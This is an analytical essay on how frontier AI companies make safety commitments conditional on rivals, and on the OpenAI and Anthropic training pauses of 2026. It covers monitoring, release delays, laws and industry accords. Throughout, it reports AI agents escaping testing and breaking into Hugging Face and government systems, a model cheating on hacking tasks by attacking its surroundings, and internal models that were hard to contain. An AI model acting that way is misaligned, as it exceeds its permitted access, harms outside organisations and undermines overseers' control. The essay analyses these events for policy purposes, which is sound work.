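Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace of AI development. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it made the change in anticipation of the problem.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, for example, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. That uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers.

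Competition is only part of the explanation, because a monopoly would have just as much trouble interpreting the tests or keeping out a foreign intelligence agency. But a monopoly could wait until it met its own safety standard, whereas Anthropic expected rivals to carry on if it waited. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

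Anthropic had also loosened the policy for reasons it did not link to competitors. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers those safeguards addressed did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. They ask why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't keep one. That question is awkward for Anthropic, which hoped its policy would start a race to the top. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and rivals could follow it just as quickly in retreating from their commitments.

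The best defence of such clauses is that a company should change a promise openly before it has to break it. Anthropic added a useful safeguard by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own less harmful by comparison. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause has no similar requirement for board approval.

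### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently in April 2026. In the February 2025 version, the company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them (Google DeepMind, 2025). It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce any changes made for this reason or to remain safer than its rivals.

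The 2026 revision added a lower set of capability levels, which Google DeepMind tracks before a model becomes severely dangerous. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, describes the new version as an improvement but calls its governance section thin. The review says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

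Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, one of the twelve policies that METR compared, allows for competitors less openly. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. If a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model may no longer uniquely enable it. A definition of danger can therefore have much the same effect as an explicit clause about competitors, without any safeguard being lowered.

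### When a conditional promise protects people

Companies have good reason to make some promises conditional on what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* showed that two developers may be able to slow down together when neither would alone. A company that promised to pause forever, whatever happened, would give its rivals less reason to join it.

Policies that depend on competitors' behaviour can be strict or lenient when evidence about those competitors is missing. OpenAI's clause requires the company to keep its safeguards in place until it confirms that a rival lacks them. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only when the company has strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful. Companies usually know little about one another's safeguards, so OpenAI's clause usually requires it to keep its own, while Anthropic's promise usually leaves it free to proceed.

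Suppose companies A, B and C have safeguards worth 90, 70 and 40 points out of 100. A has 50% of all users, B has 30% and C has 20%. Each company's policy lets it lower its safeguards to one point above its weakest rival's.

| What happens | A | B | C | Average protection per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the clause | 90 | 70 | 40 | 74 |
| A holds firm, and four in five of its users move to C | 90 | 70 | 40 | 54 |
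| A drops to B's level and keeps its users | 70 | 70 | 40 | 64 |
| A and B drop to just above C | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| C then cuts its safeguards to 10, and A and B follow | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| A law requires at least 60 from everyone | 61 | 61 | 60 | 61 |

The best argument a careful company like A has for flexibility is that a small concession protects more people than a refusal if most of its users would otherwise leave. But once A and B use all the freedom their policies allow, C's choices determine how safe all three companies are, even though C has the fewest users.

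A mistake can have the same effect. If A wrongly believes that C has fallen to 20, it may drop to 21. B and C can then cite A's drop to justify falling to 22, which leaves C almost as careless as A had feared. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously is meant to prevent this kind of error.

Promises to match careful rivals can also leave every company waiting for the others. Suppose all three companies have fallen to about 40, and each has promised to return to 90 once the other two do. Each can keep its promise without improving. For any of them to improve, one has to go first or all three have to move together. OpenAI made a similar case for common rules in December 2026, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

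Averages also obscure a difference between misuse and accidents. A terrorist can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, so C's safeguards matter most, and A may achieve little by keeping its own much stronger. But if A's model escapes during testing, A has added a separate danger, however careless C is. Each careless company adds another chance of such an accident. Rivals' behaviour is therefore a much stronger reason to relax safeguards against dangerous answers than to relax a company's control of its own systems. OpenAI's clause does not make this distinction and covers AI self-improvement as well as biological weapons and hacking.

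### What the law requires whatever rivals do

Three laws now set a minimum that a company cannot escape by pointing to its competitors.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report on new frontier models when they release them and tell the state about critical safety incidents. | In force since January 2026 |
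| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | Signed in December 2025, with duties due to start in January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. | Duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers in August 2026 |

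The American laws mainly regulate procedure. SB 53 makes a published framework enforceable, so a large developer that ignores its own rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the company chooses most of those rules, and can revise them if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A clause that lets the company respond to a rival's weaker safeguards could be legal.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its competitors were doing. Later amendments removed that ban. Amodei and others have since proposed stricter legislation.

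The EU's AI Act comes closest to the minimum standard in the example, because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. But it sets no numerical level and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. METR (2025) notes that developers who sign the code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. This standard also depends on what other companies do, but it follows the best practice among them rather than the worst. Meta refused to sign the code, though it still has to obey the Act.

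OpenAI and Anthropic keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they use to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the Californian and European rules, while its *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can therefore loosen those extra practices without changing its legal obligations.

The two OpenAI documents already differ on persuasion. OpenAI tracked this risk in its 2023 framework, on a scale whose highest level was models able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. It removed the category in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other policies. But its legal framework covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's code lists among the risks that developers must assess.

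## What the 2026 pauses show about slowing down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work between July and December 2026, even though rivals were close behind, which shows that competition does not make restraint impossible. The pauses were triggered in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. What the two companies stopped and what they continued gives some idea of how far a developer can slow down alone.

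### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first stopped using frontier models for any research that let them run code or use tools with access to the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often with tools that could do damage, and gets rewards for good results.

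On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its Preparedness Framework required this for models at the Critical level. In its two long public statements on the pause, OpenAI did not invoke the framework's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the slowdown may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly held back a model specifically over hacking.

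The restrictions on Astra did not last long. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, starting with businesses, and said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

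Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had not balanced this well enough against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

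| What the company held back | How long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks in July and August |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development | From 7 August, with the first release on 3 September |
| OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | From late September, with no end date announced at the time |
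| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September, with GPT-6.2 Astra out by 17 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at most about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1, so its customers did not wait long for a replacement. Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's main index, so OpenAI stayed near the front despite the delay.

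### How much OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI did not say in either of its two statements how much computing power it took away from frontier training. That figure would measure the slowdown better than the number of weeks, because a company can stop training one model and use the same computers for another.

Two companies could truthfully announce the same cut to work on their most dangerous models but reduce their total training by very different amounts. Suppose each uses a quarter of its research computing for those models and cuts that work by 60%, which frees 15% of the total. If one company gives 85% of the freed computing to its other models, its total computing for training falls by only about 2%. If the other gives all the freed computing to safety research and monitoring, its total falls by 15%.

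The first company would still have made itself safer for a while, since it would have run its most dangerous models less. But it would hardly have slowed its research, especially if what it learned from the other models helped it build its next big model.

OpenAI was shifting many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring, according to 杨's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's executives would not estimate how long the new procedures would delay its models. Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at the company, said in August that things were still far from back to normal.

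OpenAI's new monitoring also requires more computing. It checks the internal activity of the company's models at every step and passes anything suspicious to other AI systems, which investigate. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, though it says the figure varies a lot between tasks. At 20%, a team with a fixed number of chips would have to do about 17% less of that work (1 − 1/1.2). Unlike a pause, this reduction would last as long as the monitoring does.

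### What the time bought

OpenAI reported large improvements in Astra. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

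The pause was not the only cause of Astra's good behaviour, which OpenAI attributed to several long-running projects. The improvement also did not carry over automatically to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed OpenAI's own review within a month. But GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests, so OpenAI may well have used the extra weeks to fix the kind of fault that had stopped its predecessor.

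### Anthropic's first essay

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August. It said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article noted that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping".

On 12 September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Puel (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had argued that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the July incident had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take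 over the whole internet.

Amodei also argued that a slowdown would now be more useful than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers had little to study. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
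2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not directly slow anything down. Puel calls this the first time an AI company had promised to act alone, though modestly. OpenAI had already stopped some of its training alone a month earlier, but unlike that pause, Anthropic's promise was meant to last and gave outsiders a way to check it.

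### A delay in the month of a launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and immediately ranked first on the main indexes. Three weeks later, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

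Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that advance its models. This is a stronger sign of commitment than a new start date, because Anthropic gives up work these people could have done to improve the models it already sells.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index. The leaders are nearly level, so that difference could decide which company is first, but it would not leave Anthropic far behind.

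The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. Ortutay reports that METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if it had stopped all research for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before. It stopped much less than that, because the delay applies to pretraining and not to the rest of the company's research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026).

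Anthropic was therefore selling the best model on the market while it delayed one it had not started training. Its customers will not notice the gap until 2027, if at all, so the delay costs it less revenue than withdrawing a finished product would. The delay is still useful because better security before training starts can prevent a theft or an escape that no later safeguard could undo.

### Two weeks between generations

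Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve the capabilities of future models. The aim is to stop a runaway process in which each model quickly builds a better one without human guidance. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly a company can build each generation. If that takes *T* days and the wait is *w* days, the most generations it can build in a year is

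365 / (*T* + *w*)

| Days to build each generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

At a pace of two generations a year, Anthropic's rule would hardly be noticeable. If AI cut the time per generation to a week, the rule would reduce the number of generations by two thirds, and a 90-day wait would reduce it by more than nine tenths. So the rule slows Anthropic little now and would slow it much more in the situation it is meant for, when the company would also be most tempted to drop it.

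The calculation probably overstates the effect because it assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait, when Anthropic's staff could continue it with the previous model's help.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google was well behind OpenAI in early September but close to it again by mid-November. The pauses can't have caused much of this, since Google must have planned Gemini 4 well before them. But they didn't lead Google to hold the model back either.

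Meta also had an incident, in which one of its models in development hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). Elon Musk, who controls xAI, quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay, as did Altman. There is little public sign that Meta or xAI reduced their training in response to the pauses.

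Chinese and other developers kept releasing open-weight models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals and of open-weight releases.

Only Anthropic's behaviour looks like a response to OpenAI's. OpenAI paused in August, Amodei called for pacing in September, OpenAI paused again later that month, and Anthropic delayed its training in November. Some race models predict this kind of mutual restraint. But both companies had seen their agents break into other organisations' systems, and both faced public pressure, so each could have slowed down regardless of what the other did.

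### Customers, staff and investors

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, closing at $106.45. The week before, they had dipped below their offer price of $83. A single day's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, since other news may have moved the price. Investors may also have thought that a six-week delay was too short to matter, or that a safer company was less likely to face a ban or a lawsuit.

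OpenAI had more at stake because it was still preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman postponed the sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its decision to seek so much in September suggests that it did not expect the pauses to frighten investors.

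Customers and staff did not leave in large numbers after the pauses. The best-known resignation of these months was Coxon's, from Anthropic, and he left because he thought the industry was moving too fast. Researchers who care about safety may even prefer a company that sometimes pauses. Customers had little reason to leave, since both companies kept selling their current models during the pauses.

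The 2026 pauses are a weak test of how much a company can hold back without losing customers. A company that fell six months behind might lose them quickly, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has let itself fall that far behind.

### Who decided

Executives and researchers announced and explained these decisions. Altman, Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke for OpenAI in August, and Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. OpenAI credited its researchers with raising the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself.

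Neither of OpenAI's two statements on the summer pause mentions its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee may have acted privately, as its chair says it has done before. But there is no public record of a board forcing an unwilling chief executive to stop during these months.

The pauses depend on the same executives who decide how fast their companies move. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed a model because it acted too independently. The next day, Altman gave a speech to developers presenting new products that would let AI work more independently. During the speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

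One of OpenAI's new rules gives staff some of the power to stop work. If the company's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The rule covers individual pieces of work, not whole models, but staff can use it without first persuading the chief executive.

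### The models nobody outside can use

The pauses did not convince everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

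Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and said it might itself slow down or hold back. It has since paused the general release of new advanced models.

A halt to releases would relieve some of the commercial pressure, because companies could no longer win customers by launching first. But they could still race in private by using their best models to build the next ones. Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait apply to this internal work, so they address the employees' fears better than holding back a launch would. Six days after the Axios report, pauses of two weeks and six weeks were still much shorter than some of those employees wanted.

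### The case that the pauses were self-serving

Some critics see the pauses as advertising. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), introduced OpenAI's August announcement as the latest fashion among American AI companies for showing off their models. Their suspicion is understandable, because calling a model too dangerous to train also implies that it is very powerful, and within weeks OpenAI was selling Astra as a step towards AGI.

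Advertising does not explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The company had good reason to want a new model to show developers at its conference the next day, but it admitted that the model was not good enough and disclosed embarrassing failures.

Some also suspect that the leading developers want to protect their position. If everyone slows down, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and rich companies can follow new rules more easily than small ones. Vance hinted at something like this with his remark about a Trojan horse, and the Chinese experts interviewed in Global Times suspected an attempt to contain China.

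This objection is stronger against the calls for common rules than against the pauses themselves, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. OpenAI also paused when it was releasing models less often than its competitors, which is a poor moment to try to lock in a lead. Anthropic was ahead when it delayed, so self-interest is harder to rule out, particularly as Amodei wants other companies to follow.

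A developer could also use a pause to hide a shortage of computing power. If its new data centre is late, it has to postpone its training run, and citing safety sounds better. OpenAI's new monitoring uses a lot of computing power, so the two explanations may overlap. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people doesn't rule out a shortage, because staff who normally train models have less to do when there are too few chips. Embedded evaluators could check whether the computers were ready in November, and their findings would be more credible than either company's account.

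Mowshowitz instead doubts Amodei's belief that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, and he thinks Amodei's belief is mostly true of today's systems. But if it is false for much more capable ones, six more weeks of good engineering will not be enough, however sincere the company is.

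### What companies can agree on

Both leading companies now say they cannot slow down alone for long, and OpenAI has proposed shared safety checks that developers would have to pass before building more capable AI.

Several companies have also made a joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer should have:

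- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The fourth layer could matter most for companies such as Meta and xAI, which have had no equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee. A committee that hears directly from auditors would also depend less on the chief executive than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. But the Accord does not say the committee can stop a model, and Mark Zuckerberg could still replace Meta's directors.

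The Accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open making its measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. This is useful, but nothing they agreed to limits how fast they develop models. A developer could carry out all four layers perfectly and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

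### Competition law

Companies that agree on how fast to develop AI may have trouble with competition law. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more for less. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised each other to release nothing new before June, their agreement could closely resemble a cartel's, even if their motive was safety. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

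Competition law limits how far AI developers can coordinate a slowdown. Each company can decide for itself to slow down, even if it hopes others will do the same, and competitors can usually work together on safety standards and tests. Agreeing on launch dates, or on how much computing each may use, is riskier. Even a public offer to slow down if a rival does might attract a regulator's attention.

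Antitrust law limits AI companies to the forms of restraint that work least well against a race. They can copy each other's pauses, but they cannot easily promise in advance to keep them. There is good reason for this obstacle, because the three leading developers would save a great deal of money if they all stopped competing, and a judge could not easily tell a safety agreement from an excuse. Congress could pass an exemption, or it could set the pace by law so that the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

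### Amodei's proposals for a law

The second essay sets out what such a law should contain. Amodei lists five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of the models they release commercially.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, carry out rigorous and mandatory tests.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
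5. Nobody may train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

Unlike the Accord, the last two would slow every American developer at once, so a careful company would not lose customers to a careless American rival. They would also require someone to define the thresholds and judge whether safety had improved enough, which companies have often struggled to do for their own models.

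Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also says that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are not aligned. These positions are some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants only rules that protect it. A company seeking protection would ask for one weak national standard and immunity if it complied.

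After the summer's incidents, some members of Congress also pushed for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Any such bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has so far preferred to let the companies regulate themselves.

### Talks with China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down in the United States, keeping advanced chips out of China and negotiating. He supports three bills that would tighten chip controls. Mowshowitz also supports them and agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

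During Xi's visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would not limit how fast anyone trains a model, but it could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would also give officials in both countries some practice at telling each other about failures, which they would need before either could trust the other to keep to a slower pace.
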